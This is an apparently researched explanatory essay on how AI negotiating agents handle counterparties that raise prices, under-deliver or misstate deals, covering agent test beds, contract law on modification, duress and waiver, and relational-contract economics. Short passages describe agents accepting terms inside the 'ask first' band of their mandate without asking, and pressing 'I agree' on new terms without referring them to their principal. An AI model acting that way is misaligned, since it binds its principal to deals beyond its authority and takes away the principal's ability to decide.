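# How AI Negotiating Agents Should Respond When the Other Party Changes the Terms

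## Changed terms and the replies open to an agent

AI negotiating agents are programs that bargain over price, delivery and other terms on behalf of a person or a firm. Some also carry out the deals they make by placing orders, checking what arrives and releasing payments. These deals can run for months, and in that time the counterparty (the other side of the deal) may raise the price, ship less than it promised, hold back a payment, or give an account of the deal that does not match the record. Lawyers and economists have long asked how a person or a firm should respond to such changes, but researchers have only recently begun to test the question for AI agents.

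Most of the agents discussed here are language-model agents, which are programs built on a large language model that take actions, such as sending offers or payments, towards a goal someone has given them. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. The counterparty may be a person, a firm or another agent.

An agent's mandate is what the principal has authorised it to agree to, including its limits and the points on which it must ask first. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a test of consumer negotiations in which the mandate has two thresholds. Someone selling a bicycle might tell the agent to accept $500 or more on the spot, to ask about anything between $425 and $500, and never to go below $425. In 30% of the test's situations, the simulated principal tightens the lower limit partway through, and an agreement that meets only the old limit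 counts as a breach of the agent's duty. The mandate can therefore change during a negotiation too, and an agent that tracks only the counterparty will miss such changes.

### Deals that nobody watches step by step

Firms have already handed some of this work to software. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a progression from tools that advise a human negotiator, through systems that adjust prices within set limits, to systems that handle deals from start to finish. Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, a person still approves the final agreement. The trade press often fails to distinguish between these cases. For example, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as firms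 that run AI negotiators at scale on binding contracts.

A small experiment involved people even less. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and none of them went back to its human for approval. (Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should be deployed this way.) But these were one-off sales of things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees handed the goods over themselves, so no agent had to maintain a deal over time.

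Carrying out a deal takes many more steps than making one. A year of weekly deliveries, each with its own payment, creates over a hundred chances for something to differ from what the parties agreed. People could check every one, but they tend not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. The company suggests this is likely in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. New users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent as it works.

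It is hard to say how far this carries over to trade, because software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, while sales, finance and e-commerce came to a few percent each. A programmer often gets an error message when an agent goes wrong, but a purchasing manager may get no warning when a supplier ships 6% less than it should.

The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, has a "Human Not Present" mode in which the user signs a set of constraints and the agent later completes a purchase that fits them. The merchant signs the exact basket, and the agent's approval contains a cryptographic fingerprint of that basket. If the merchant then changes the price, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval fails. This handles changes between approval and payment, but only for one checkout at a time. The signed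 records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the handling of the dispute to others.

An agent's reply to a change can also bind its principal. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact as law. It covers systems that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person", and it applies to modifying and ending contracts as well as forming them. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes the system's action to whoever uses it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Where a country has enacted these rules, a buyer whose agent accepts a higher price overnight could not escape it merely because nobody read the message. Under an optional article, however, the counterparty cannot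 rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the counterparty knew or should have known this.

The explanatory text from the United Nations describes automation as creating a "disconnect" between the parties and their contractual actions that grows as the systems become more sophisticated. Firms can try to manage this disconnect by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for doing so, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. One clause requires each firm to set its system's parameters to match the contract.

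### The forms a change can take

A unilateral change is a change to an agreed term that one party makes or announces without the other's consent. If both parties consent to the new terms, they have renegotiated. A breach is a failure to do what the deal requires. A supplier that announces a price increase for next month has not yet failed to deliver anything. If it ships 940 units against an order for 1,000, it is in breach, whether or not it tells the buyer about the shortfall.

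Changes reach an agent in several forms:

- An open demand for a new price: "From next month the units will cost $11.50 instead of $10."
- Silent under-delivery or underpayment: 940 units arrive with an invoice for 1,000.
- A false account of what the parties agreed: "As we settled in March, freight is extra", when the March messages show that the price included freight.
- Use of a clause that reserves the right to change terms: a software vendor raises its fee under a clause that lets it do so on 30 days' notice.
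- A switch of offer just before closing: a dealer who quoted for a new machine sends papers for a refurbished one on the day of signing.
- A request based on hardship: a bakery asks for more per loaf because the price of flour has doubled, and offers to show its invoices.

An open demand tells the agent that something has changed, but the agent has to detect a silent change itself, and even then may not know whether it was deliberate. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulate a catering contract that runs for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Both sides see what the customer pays and what the supplier delivers. Only the supplier sees its stock, the current price of ingredients, and how much of its food spoiled or went missing on the way. A customer that receives too few meals therefore cannot tell bad luck from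 cheating. Underpayment is easier to interpret, and in these simulations it typically came at the very end, when the customer had received all the goods and kept the last payment.

The other party may misstate the deal by lying or misremembering, and the agent needs a record of what was said before it can challenge either. A clause reserving the right to change terms does not fit neatly within the definition of a unilateral change, since the buyer agreed to the clause but not to the particular figure. Whether such a clause is enforceable is a legal question. Economists have noticed, however, that a party can behave badly without breaking any formal term. The review *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships* (Wathne and Heide, 2000) gives the example of Taco Bell, which began opening small concession stands with a limited menu in the late 1980s. Existing franchisees, who had invested heavily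 in their own restaurants, feared that the stands would take their customers. Oliver Williamson, the economist whose work the review builds on, called such conduct "lawful opportunism".

Williamson's general definition of opportunism was "self-interest seeking with guile". Wathne and Heide divide it into a passive kind, such as a retailer that takes money to display a promotion and never puts it up, and an active kind, such as a dealer that sells in a territory its contract forbids. They exclude changes that both parties agree to, compensated breaches, misunderstandings, and honest disagreements about what the contract meant. These exclusions matter because an agent may see the same invoice whether it results from a misunderstanding or a trick.

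For changed terms, it is more useful to define opportunism narrowly, as demanding better terms because the other party is now dependent, not because circumstances have changed. (Wathne and Heide would also require a norm in that relationship against exploiting dependence.) Economists call this hold-up when the dependence comes from money the other party has already sunk into the deal. Hardship is a change of circumstances that makes the agreed terms much more costly for one party. An agent can't tell opportunism from hardship by the form of the change alone, because a plea of hardship can be invented and a supplier that curtly demands more money may really be losing money on every unit.

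### What the agent can do

Accepting is the simplest reply, and if the agent has the authority to accept, doing so turns a unilateral change into a renegotiation. An agent that needs the goods but disputes the price can perform under protest by paying and stating in writing that it does not accept the change and may claim the difference back. An agent can also ask for reasons or proof, such as the supplier's own invoices, or make a counter-offer, such as a smaller rise or the full rise for only three months.

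Withholding in proportion means reducing payment to match the shortfall. If 940 of 1,000 units arrive at $10 each, the agent pays $9,400. Contracts can provide for this, and Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation supports such a clause. It also supports a clause that carries the missing quantity into the next delivery, and a harsher one that ends the dealings after any violation. Once the parties have agreed on a deduction, a short delivery may no longer count as a wrong. Wathne and Heide treat shirking that the contract has already priced in as conduct within its limits.

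The agent can also leave. A party's outside option is what it gets if it leaves the deal, and a threat to leave is weak when that option is poor. The agent can also report the counterparty to a platform or claim for its losses. Or it can refer the matter to its principal, which it must do whenever the new terms fall within the part of the mandate marked "ask first". In Liu's test, accepting an offer in that band without approval is a breach of duty, however good the offer. Asking takes only one turn in the test, but in a real negotiation the agent may wait a weekend for an answer while a truck is held up.

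An agent can combine many of these replies, for example by paying this month's invoice under protest while asking for proof of the supplier's costs and writing to its principal. Neither test bed covers the whole range. Liu's agents can propose, refuse, ask the principal, escalate to someone higher up in the counterparty's organisation, or walk away, but the episode ends with the agreement, so they never perform it. Sajja and Zimmermann's agents perform the contract week by week, but they cannot exchange messages after signing it, which rules out questions, protests and counter-offers.

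Some replies make sense only if the parties expect to deal again. In economics, a relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because the future relationship is worth more to them than the gain from breaking it. That worth depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ = 0.9 and each period is a month, $100 next month is worth $90 today, and $100 the month after is worth $81. A party's reputation is what others infer from its record about how it will behave.

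Defection, in a game, is taking the self-serving action instead of the cooperative or promised one, and breach is one form of it. An agent that practises conditional compliance keeps the deal for as long as the other party keeps it and protects itself once the other party does not. Sajja and Zimmermann give this a precise form. Let D = 0 while the agent has seen no violation, and D = 1 from the first violation it sees:

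- while D = 0, the agent does whatever earns it most within the terms of the contract;
- once D = 1, it does whatever earns it most against a counterparty that exploits anyone who complies.

In the simulation, the best protection against such an exploiter is to stop paying or delivering altogether. Once D leaves 0 it never returns, so an apology or a repaired mistake has no effect under this rule. The rule also responds only to violations, so a letter proposing a new price leaves D at 0 until the supplier fails to deliver on the old terms.

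### A price rise in month four

Suppose a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent agree on 1,000 units a month at $10 each. A unit is worth $14 to the buyer and costs the supplier $7 to make. The buyer could get the same units elsewhere at $12, and the supplier could sell them elsewhere at $8.50. Both sides keep to the agreement for three months. In month four, the supplier announces that the price is now $11.50.

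At $10 the buyer gains $4 a unit, or $4,000 a month, and the supplier gains $3,000 a month. The new price shifts $1,500 a month from the buyer to the supplier, which leaves the buyer with $2,500 and the supplier with $4,500. If they stop trading, the buyer gains $2,000 a month from its other source and the supplier gains $1,500 from its other customers.

If the supplier's cost has instead risen from $7 to $10.50 and nothing has changed on the buyer's side, the supplier loses $500 a month at the agreed price of $10 and gains $1,000 a month at $11.50. Selling elsewhere at $8.50 would lose it $2 per unit, so it would stop producing if it lost this deal.

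| Monthly gain | Buyer | Supplier, if a unit costs it $7 | Supplier, if a unit costs it $10.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $10 | $4,000 | $3,000 | −$500 |
| Deal at $11.50 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $1,000 |
| No deal | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 |

The supplier's agent sends the same message in both versions, and the buyer's agent cannot see what a unit costs to make.

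## What the law lets a party do when terms are changed

A judge hearing a dispute over the supplier's demand for $11.50 initially knows little more than the buyer's agent did in month four. Courts have judged such demands for over two hundred years, mostly by deciding when a party that gave in can later go back on its agreement.

In the United States, many of the rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with local variations. Article 2 covers sales of goods, so it would govern the supplier's sale of 1,000 units a month. Contracts for services, such as cleaning or consulting, fall mostly under the common law, which judges have developed case by case.

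### Extra pay for work already promised

At common law, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Under the traditional pre-existing duty rule, a court will not enforce a promise to pay a party extra for doing what it already owes, because that party gives nothing new. The standard American example is *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

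In the spring of 1900 the Alaska Packers' Association hired men in San Francisco to fish for salmon in Alaska. Quimbee's *Alaska Packers’ Association v. Domenico*, a case summary, gives the first group's pay as $50 for the season plus two cents for each salmon they helped to catch. A second group signed on similar terms at $60. The company had about $150,000 invested in its cannery at Pyramid Harbor, where the season was short. In May, just as the season was opening, the men stopped work together and demanded $100 each. The company could not replace them. After several days the superintendent gave in and had a clerk copy out the contracts with the new figure, although he later testified that he had told the men he had no authority to change anything.

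When the men got back to San Francisco, the company refused to pay more than the original sums. A trial judge sided with the men, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that even if the superintendent had authority to agree, the promise was not binding, because the men had given nothing for it beyond the work they already owed. The men had also pleaded a kind of hardship, saying that the company's nets were rotten, which would have reduced their per-fish earnings. The trial judge found the nets serviceable.

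The rule stops this sort of opportunism without any inquiry into motive, but for the same reason it can defeat a price increase agreed in good faith. Suppose the buyer in the example learns that the supplier's costs really have risen to $10.50, and freely agrees to pay $11.50 to keep the supplier in business. The supplier still provides only the units it already owed, so under the old rule the buyer could later refuse to pay the increase. A supplier that wanted to extort the buyer could also try to get around the rule by adding something trivial, such as delivery a day early.

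Courts have loosened the rule for changes made honestly. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a refuse collector had a five-year contract with the city of Newport, Rhode Island, at $137,000 a year. Both sides had expected 20 to 25 new homes a year, but 400 appeared, and the city council agreed to pay him an extra $10,000 a year. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld the increase as a fair response to growth that neither side had anticipated.

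### Good faith, duress and hardship

For goods, UCC section 2-209 drops the requirement altogether. In the wording of the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025), an agreement modifying a sales contract "needs no consideration to be binding". Good faith takes its place as the safeguard. Under the official comments, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a modification that one party extorts "without legitimate commercial reason" has no effect, and a token extra does not rescue it. A market shift that turns the deal into a loss may be reason enough, even when it is too small to excuse the party from performing. (Most states did not enact the comments, so a party can argue that they are not law, but courts often follow them.)

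If a unit costs the supplier $7 to make, the supplier earns $3 on each one at the agreed price and has no evident reason for the increase. A buyer that gave in would have a good argument that the new price never bound it. If a unit costs $10.50 to make, the supplier loses 50 cents on each one. That is the kind of reason the comments describe, so an increase the buyer agreed to would probably be enforceable. The buyer can still insist on $10, because American courts rarely excuse a seller from its contract over a cost increase of this size.

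The way the supplier asks matters too. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a guide to American sales law, lists a threat to breach as a common example of bad faith. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeals court accepted that rising costs gave a steelmaker a sound commercial reason to seek more than the low prices it had agreed to. The steelmaker still lost, because it had told its customers that it would ship nothing at the old price and did not honestly believe that the contract allowed this. A supplier in real difficulty therefore does better to show its cost records than to threaten, since they would also help it defend the new price later. This gives an honest supplier a reason to provide cost invoices when an agent asks for them.

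A buyer that accepts a higher price without complaint can weaken its case for challenging it later. In *Crane v. Progressive Enterprises* (1976), a federal court in Virginia held such a buyer to the new price, reasoning that it should have shown some protest so that the seller knew it had not agreed freely. Language models tend to write politely, and a message like "Happy to confirm the new price!" would make it harder for the buyer to show extortion.

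Economic duress is a separate defence, and it depends largely on whether the party that gave in had a reasonable alternative. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral had a $6 million contract to supply radar sets to the US Navy and bought gear parts for them from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices on the existing order and all the parts orders for the new contract. Loral tried the ten other manufacturers on its approved list, found none that could deliver in time, and gave in. New York's highest court let it recover the price increases.

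The buyer in the example would struggle to prove duress, because it can buy the units elsewhere at $12 and claim the difference from the supplier. Its position would be much closer to Loral's if the other source needed three months to start and the buyer's production line would stop in the meantime.

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts treat hardship more generously than American law does. An intergovernmental institute in Rome publishes them, and they apply mainly where the parties or their arbitrators adopt them. Hardship requires an event that fundamentally alters the balance of the contract, by raising one side's costs or reducing the value of what it receives. The disadvantaged party must also show four things:

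- the event happened, or became known to it, after the parties made the contract;
- it could not reasonably have taken the event into account at that time;
- the event was beyond its control;
- it had not assumed the risk.

A party in hardship may request renegotiation, but it must do so promptly and give reasons. The request does not by itself entitle the party to withhold performance, so a supplier that stops shipping while it pleads hardship exceeds its rights. If the talks fail, either side can go to court, and the court may end the contract or adapt it.

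In a comment to the 1994 edition, the drafters suggested that a change of 50% or more in the cost of performance would probably be fundamental, though they dropped the figure from later editions. The supplier's increase from $7 to $10.50 is exactly 50%, but if its costs have not changed, the supplier cannot meet the definition. Under these rules, a buyer's agent would have to answer a genuine request with more than a flat refusal, whereas under American law it could refuse by citing the contract.

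### What silence can cost

If a supplier changes the terms and the buyer keeps paying, the change may take effect without anyone's signature. Under UCC section 1-303, a "course of performance" arises when a contract calls for repeated performance and one side, knowing what the other is doing and having a chance to object, accepts it. Courts can treat this as evidence that the parties modified a term, or that one of them waived it (gave up its right to insist on it).

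Suppose the buyer's agent pays whatever the latest invoice shows. By the end of month nine, it has paid six invoices at $11.50, a total of $9,000 more than the contract required. The supplier can argue that the buyer accepted the new price and so waived the original one. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that if the waiver is valid, the supplier did not breach the contract by charging more. In many states, a buyer also cannot recover money that it paid voluntarily with full knowledge of the facts.

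The buyer can usually get the old price back for future deliveries. Section 2-209 lets a party retract a waiver by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that retracting it would be unjust. A supplier that had signed a year's contract for more expensive raw materials because it was relying on the new price might fall under this exception.

Judges disagree about when accepting a change without objection waives the original term. In *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters* (1986), a buyer accepted late deliveries for months, then ended the contract and sued over the delays. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority, held that an informal change works as a waiver only if the other side relied on it. Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented. He argued that a waiver must be able to exist without reliance, because the statute lets a party retract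 a waiver unless the other side has relied on it.

Many firms have contracts that allow changes only in a signed writing. The official comments describe this requirement as protection against false claims of oral changes, such as the supplier's claim that "we settled in March" on extra freight. It protects the buyer less from its own behaviour, because an ineffective attempt to modify the contract can still operate as a waiver. The buyer's agent may also supply the required signature. New York's version of section 2-209 has accepted a "signed writing or other signed record" since June 3, 2026, and an email from the agent agreeing to $11.50 might well count as one.

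A firm whose agent paid those invoices might argue that nobody knew about the new price, but it is unclear whether that argument would succeed. Under the UCC, an organisation cannot plead ignorance of something it would have learned through ordinary diligence. In traditional agency law, what a human agent knows generally counts as known to the principal, and the legal scholar Deborah DeMott has considered what would follow if courts applied this rule to AI. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) urges caution because a firm could be deemed to know everything its software had processed. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish what the user of an automated system knows or intends, but left the question to judges.

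### Steps short of walking away

The easiest protection is to state an objection while still performing. Under UCC section 1-308, a party that performs "under protest" or "without prejudice" keeps the rights it reserves. The buyer's agent can pay $11,500 for month four and write that it does so under protest and will claim back $1,500. The buyer then keeps receiving the goods without its payment looking like consent to the increase.

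A buyer that accepts goods loses any remedy for a defect or shortfall unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the problem or should have discovered it. If 940 units arrive against an order for 1,000, the agent has to count them and report the shortfall. After giving notice, the buyer can deduct its losses from what it still owes under the same contract. It usually cannot cancel a year of deliveries over a 6% shortfall, because section 2-612 allows this only when the problem substantially impairs the value of the whole contract. An agent that followed the rule in Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation, under which one violation ends cooperation for good, could therefore put its own principal in breach.

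If a party has reasonable grounds to doubt that the other will perform, section 2-609 lets it send a written demand for adequate assurance. While it waits, it may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, but it must still pay for what it has already received. If no adequate assurance comes within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, the failure counts as repudiation, meaning an advance refusal to perform. The buyer's agent could write, "Please confirm by the 15th that you will ship next month's 1,000 units at $10." Such a demand is useful when the agent cannot tell a bluff from a refusal, because it leads to either an answer or a clear legal position.

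Under Section 2-610, a party facing a repudiation can wait for a commercially reasonable time or pursue its remedies immediately, and in either case it can suspend its own performance. According to the official comments, a demand for more money becomes a repudiation when it fairly reads as a statement that the party will perform only on terms that go beyond the contract. "We would like $11.50 from next month" falls short of this, while "we will not ship at $10" probably meets it. An agent that mistakes a request for a refusal and stops paying may commit the first breach.

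After a repudiation, the buyer can buy elsewhere, which the UCC calls cover, and claim the extra cost. If the contract price was $10 a unit and the replacement costs $12, the claim on 1,000 units a month is $2,000 a month. The buyer must also limit its losses, so if it could have bought at $12 but let its production line stand idle, it generally cannot recover the resulting lost profits. Damages are meant to compensate, so courts strike out contract clauses that set an unreasonably large sum as a penalty, although some automated negotiation protocols build in penalties for backing out.

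### Clauses that reserve a right to change terms

The software vendor that raises its fee on 30 days' notice, as its contract allows, is in a stronger position than the supplier because its customer agreed to the procedure. But for goods, the UCC requires a party that has the power to set a price to do so in good faith. Courts have also refused to enforce changes made without adequate notice, changes that went beyond what the clause covered, and changes made under a power so broad that the party holding it had promised nothing.

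In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted new terms on its website that added charges and required disputes to go to arbitration. Joe Douglas, a customer, said he paid automatically by credit card, never had reason to visit the site, and found out about the changes only after four years. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer has no duty to keep checking a website for changes. It is unclear whether a court would be as sympathetic to a firm whose software could check the page every hour.

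In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court refused to enforce a new arbitration clause, even though customers had received notice of it in an insert with their bills. The bank had reserved a right to change its terms, but the court found that this right did not cover adding an arbitration clause, because the original agreements had not dealt with how to resolve disputes.

Recent rulings on online terms depend heavily on what the user saw. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two federal appeals decisions from 2026 on arbitration clauses. One court released a customer because the link to the terms was too inconspicuous, and the other held a customer to an offer agreement. *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, describes a more direct way to change terms, in which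 a financial app made users who had not accepted the current terms press "I agree" to continue. An agent told to keep an app working might press such a button without treating it as a renegotiation. It would need instructions to refer new terms to its principal for a decision, and to note when they take effect and how long the principal has to leave.

### When the agent's answer binds its principal

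Suppose the supplier's message arrives at 2 a.m. and the buyer's agent replies, "Agreed, $11.50." Most states have enacted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under section 14, as set out in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's purchasing agents can probably bind their users. Section 14 mentions only forming contracts, but a modification is also an agreement.

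Under UETA, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* and elsewhere, ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so the tests of good faith and duress apply to an agent's "Agreed" as they would to a manager's. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* considers a case where a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. The user may well be responsible to the shop and may have little claim against the agent's developer, since developers' terms often disclaim liability. The official comments to UETA trace the necessary intention to the "programming and use of the machine", which is hard to apply when one company programs the agent and another uses it.

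Whether the other side knew of the agent's limits could therefore matter a lot, as it does under the UNCITRAL Model Law's optional article on unexpected actions. That article is meant for outcomes that the party using the agent would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A rise to $11.50 from a system that negotiates prices hardly qualifies, though a rise to $40 might. A buyer could also state at the start that no price change takes effect until a named manager signs it. This would make it harder for the supplier to claim that it trusted the agent's reply, without revealing anything about the highest price the buyer would pay.

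A principal can also bind itself after its agent has agreed to a deal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) points to ratification, under which a firm may become bound by a deal its agent had no authority to make. If the manager reads the message at 9 a.m. and accepts the next delivery at the new price without comment, the firm may be bound whether or not the agent had authority to agree to that price.

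Courts have so far treated these systems as tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can change a contract.

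On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case under a federal anti-hacking law, that when an AI shopping assistant works through a person's browser, the person is the one using Amazon's website. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stresses that the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Under agency law, a legal agent must be a person, so DeMott similarly views the AI as an instrument of whoever deploys it.

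New legislation has been slow. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was weighing whether to adopt the UNCITRAL text or issue voluntary guidance. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven committees, none of them on AI agents. Firms whose agents are trading now will have to rely on the older rules and their own contracts.

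### Deals too small for a court

Almost all of this law comes from disputes that someone thought worth the cost of a lawsuit. If the supplier's deal runs for a year, a buyer that pays $11.50 under protest from month four has a claim for 9 × $1,500 = $13,500. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, who could easily cost more than this. If the supplier is abroad, the buyer may also have to enforce its judgment in another country. Moffatt could pursue the few hundred dollars he was awarded because British Columbia runs an inexpensive online tribunal for small claims.

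In the 1960s, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that people seldom invoke contract law when a deal goes wrong, even between larger firms. Decided cases are therefore a poor guide to how often counterparties change terms or which replies work best in ordinary trade. They would not include, for example, a buyer that protested politely, got the old price back and went on trading for ten years.

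## Relational contract theory and the hold-up problem

If nobody is going to sue, a supplier needs some other reason to keep to $10. Lawyers and economists have both looked for that reason in the relationship between the two sides. Both use the term "relational contracts", but they mean different things by it and would give a buyer's agent different advice about a changed price.

### Two meanings of one term

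The legal meaning of "relational contract" comes from Ian Macneil, a law professor at Cornell. He thought almost every exchange is part of a relationship, and that lawyers were wrong to picture a contract as a single exchange between strangers. In his view, the relationship's norms govern whatever the document doesn't cover. These norms include reciprocity, flexibility, carrying out plans and preserving the relationship.

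*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) adopts Macneil's three types of contract law. Classical contract law suits trades in which the parties' identities don't matter, and it relies on formal documents and legal rules. Neoclassical contract law deals with long-term contracts under uncertainty, which leave gaps that the parties or an arbitrator fill using the original agreement as a guide. In a fully relational contract, they look to the whole relationship as it has developed, and the original agreement may count for little.

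A buyer's agent that followed Macneil would therefore look beyond the $10 in the contract. It would check how the two firms had handled earlier cost changes and whether the supplier had once waited two months for a late payment without complaint. This fits Macaulay's *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, which reports a reluctance to litigate in countries with very different economic systems.

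But Macneil's norms do not produce a figure, and they can conflict, since flexibility favours paying the supplier more and carrying out plans favours $10. Courts have made limited use of the idea, although in 2019 England's High Court held that the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches were relational, and that both sides therefore owed each other good faith.

Economists use the term more narrowly, for an agreement that the parties keep for the sake of future trade. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, credit the word to the legal literature, especially Macneil. They point out that such an agreement can depend on things that both parties see but no court could check, such as how much care a supplier takes. Because no court will enforce the agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that neither party would gain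 by breaking it.

Most commercial deals are enforced partly by outsiders and partly by the parties themselves. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* follows economists such as Jonathan Levin in treating both parts as a single agreement. The formal part, which outsiders enforce, can be stricter than what the parties actually do, as when managers routinely let employees bend official attendance rules.

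When circumstances change, the economists advise looking for new terms that both sides would rather keep than abandon. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002) calls this "relational adaptation", and Gibbons, Baker and Murphy have since studied how a formal contract between firms can make it easier. In their analysis, whether the supplier deserves a higher price matters only if an unfair outcome would change what someone does next.

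### When future trade outweighs a price rise

Let G be what a party gains today by breaking the deal, and L what it loses in every later period because the relationship has ended. Discounted by δ, the later losses add up to δL + δ²L + … = δL/(1−δ) today, so the party keeps the deal only if

G ≤ δL/(1−δ), which is the same as δ ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose the supplier whose units cost $7 to make demands $11.50 in month four, and the buyer pays because it needs the goods that month, then leaves for good. The supplier earns $4,500 instead of $3,000 in month four, so G is $1,500. From month five it sells elsewhere and earns $1,500 a month instead of $3,000, so L is also $1,500. The supplier keeps the old price only if δ/(1−δ) is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.5.

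A supplier would pass this test easily if only borrowing costs mattered, since a firm that can borrow at 10% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99. But the supplier must also consider the chance that trade will end for some other reason. If it thinks there is only an even chance each month that the buyer will still be ordering, its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 0.5, and it raises the price. A supplier that is close to bankruptcy, or has heard that the buyer is about to drop the product, is therefore more likely to raise the price than you would expect from its record.

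The result is also sensitive to what the supplier stands to lose:

| Situation when the supplier demands $11.50 | Gain now (G) | Monthly loss later (L) | Lowest δ that keeps the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price $10, other customers pay $8.50 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 0.50 |
| Other customers now pay $9.50 | $1,500 | $500 | 0.75 |
| Other customers now pay $10 | $1,500 | $0 | none |
| Agreed price only $9, other customers pay $8.50 | $2,500 | $500 | 0.83 |
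| Agreed price $10, but a unit now costs $10.50 to make | $1,500 | −$500 | none |

When the supplier's outside option improves, it loses less if this buyer leaves, so the agreement weakens. Baker and colleagues find that even a mediocre open market can rule out a better informal agreement, because anyone who breaks the agreement still has a tolerable alternative.

Rewarding a negotiating agent for the lowest price can make the supplier less reliable. In the $9 row, the agent saves $1,000 a month by bargaining the supplier down from $10, but this leaves the supplier with much less reason to keep its word. *Contingent Penalty and Contingent Renewal Supply Contracts in High-Tech Industry* (Meijer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2021) studies makers of aircraft and chip-making machines, who cannot verify how much capacity a supplier has set aside for them. A fine large enough to motivate the supplier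 may be more than it could pay. In the paper's model, the manufacturer can instead renew the contract for the next product generation only if the supplier met all the demand for the current one. This can lead the supplier to build the right capacity, but the manufacturer has to leave it some of the profit, because a supplier that earns nothing from the contract has no reason to want it renewed.

In the last row, no discount factor is high enough. If each unit really costs $10.50, the supplier loses money every month it keeps its promise, so expecting more months only gives it more reason to break it. Unless a court enforces the old price, it won't last. Any price between $10.50 and $12 would still leave both sides better off than ending the relationship. At $11.50 the supplier earns $1,000 a month. If it later pushed for $12, it would gain $500 once and risk losing that $1,000 every month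 afterwards. It would keep to $11.50 with a δ as low as one-third, so the new price would be more stable than the old one ever was.

### An end date and a threat that costs money

Suppose both sides know that the deal will end after month 12. In month 12 the supplier has no future sales to lose, so it demands $11.50, and the buyer pays because its other source charges $12. Both can foresee this in month 11, when good behaviour can no longer get the buyer a $10 price in month 12, so the supplier has no reason to keep the price at $10 in month 11 either. The same reasoning applies to month 10, and so on back to the start. Firms rarely reason all the way back like this, but the approaching end can still affect behaviour, as the late underpayments in Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation showed. A buyer's agent can reduce the problem by leaving renewal open for as long as possible.

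The weaker point in the 0.5 result is the buyer's threat to leave. The buyer still gains $2,500 a month at $11.50 but only $2,000 if it leaves, so leaving would cost it $500 a month for as long as the deal would have lasted. A supplier that has worked this out may expect the buyer to complain but stay. L is then zero, and no amount of patience protects the $10 price.

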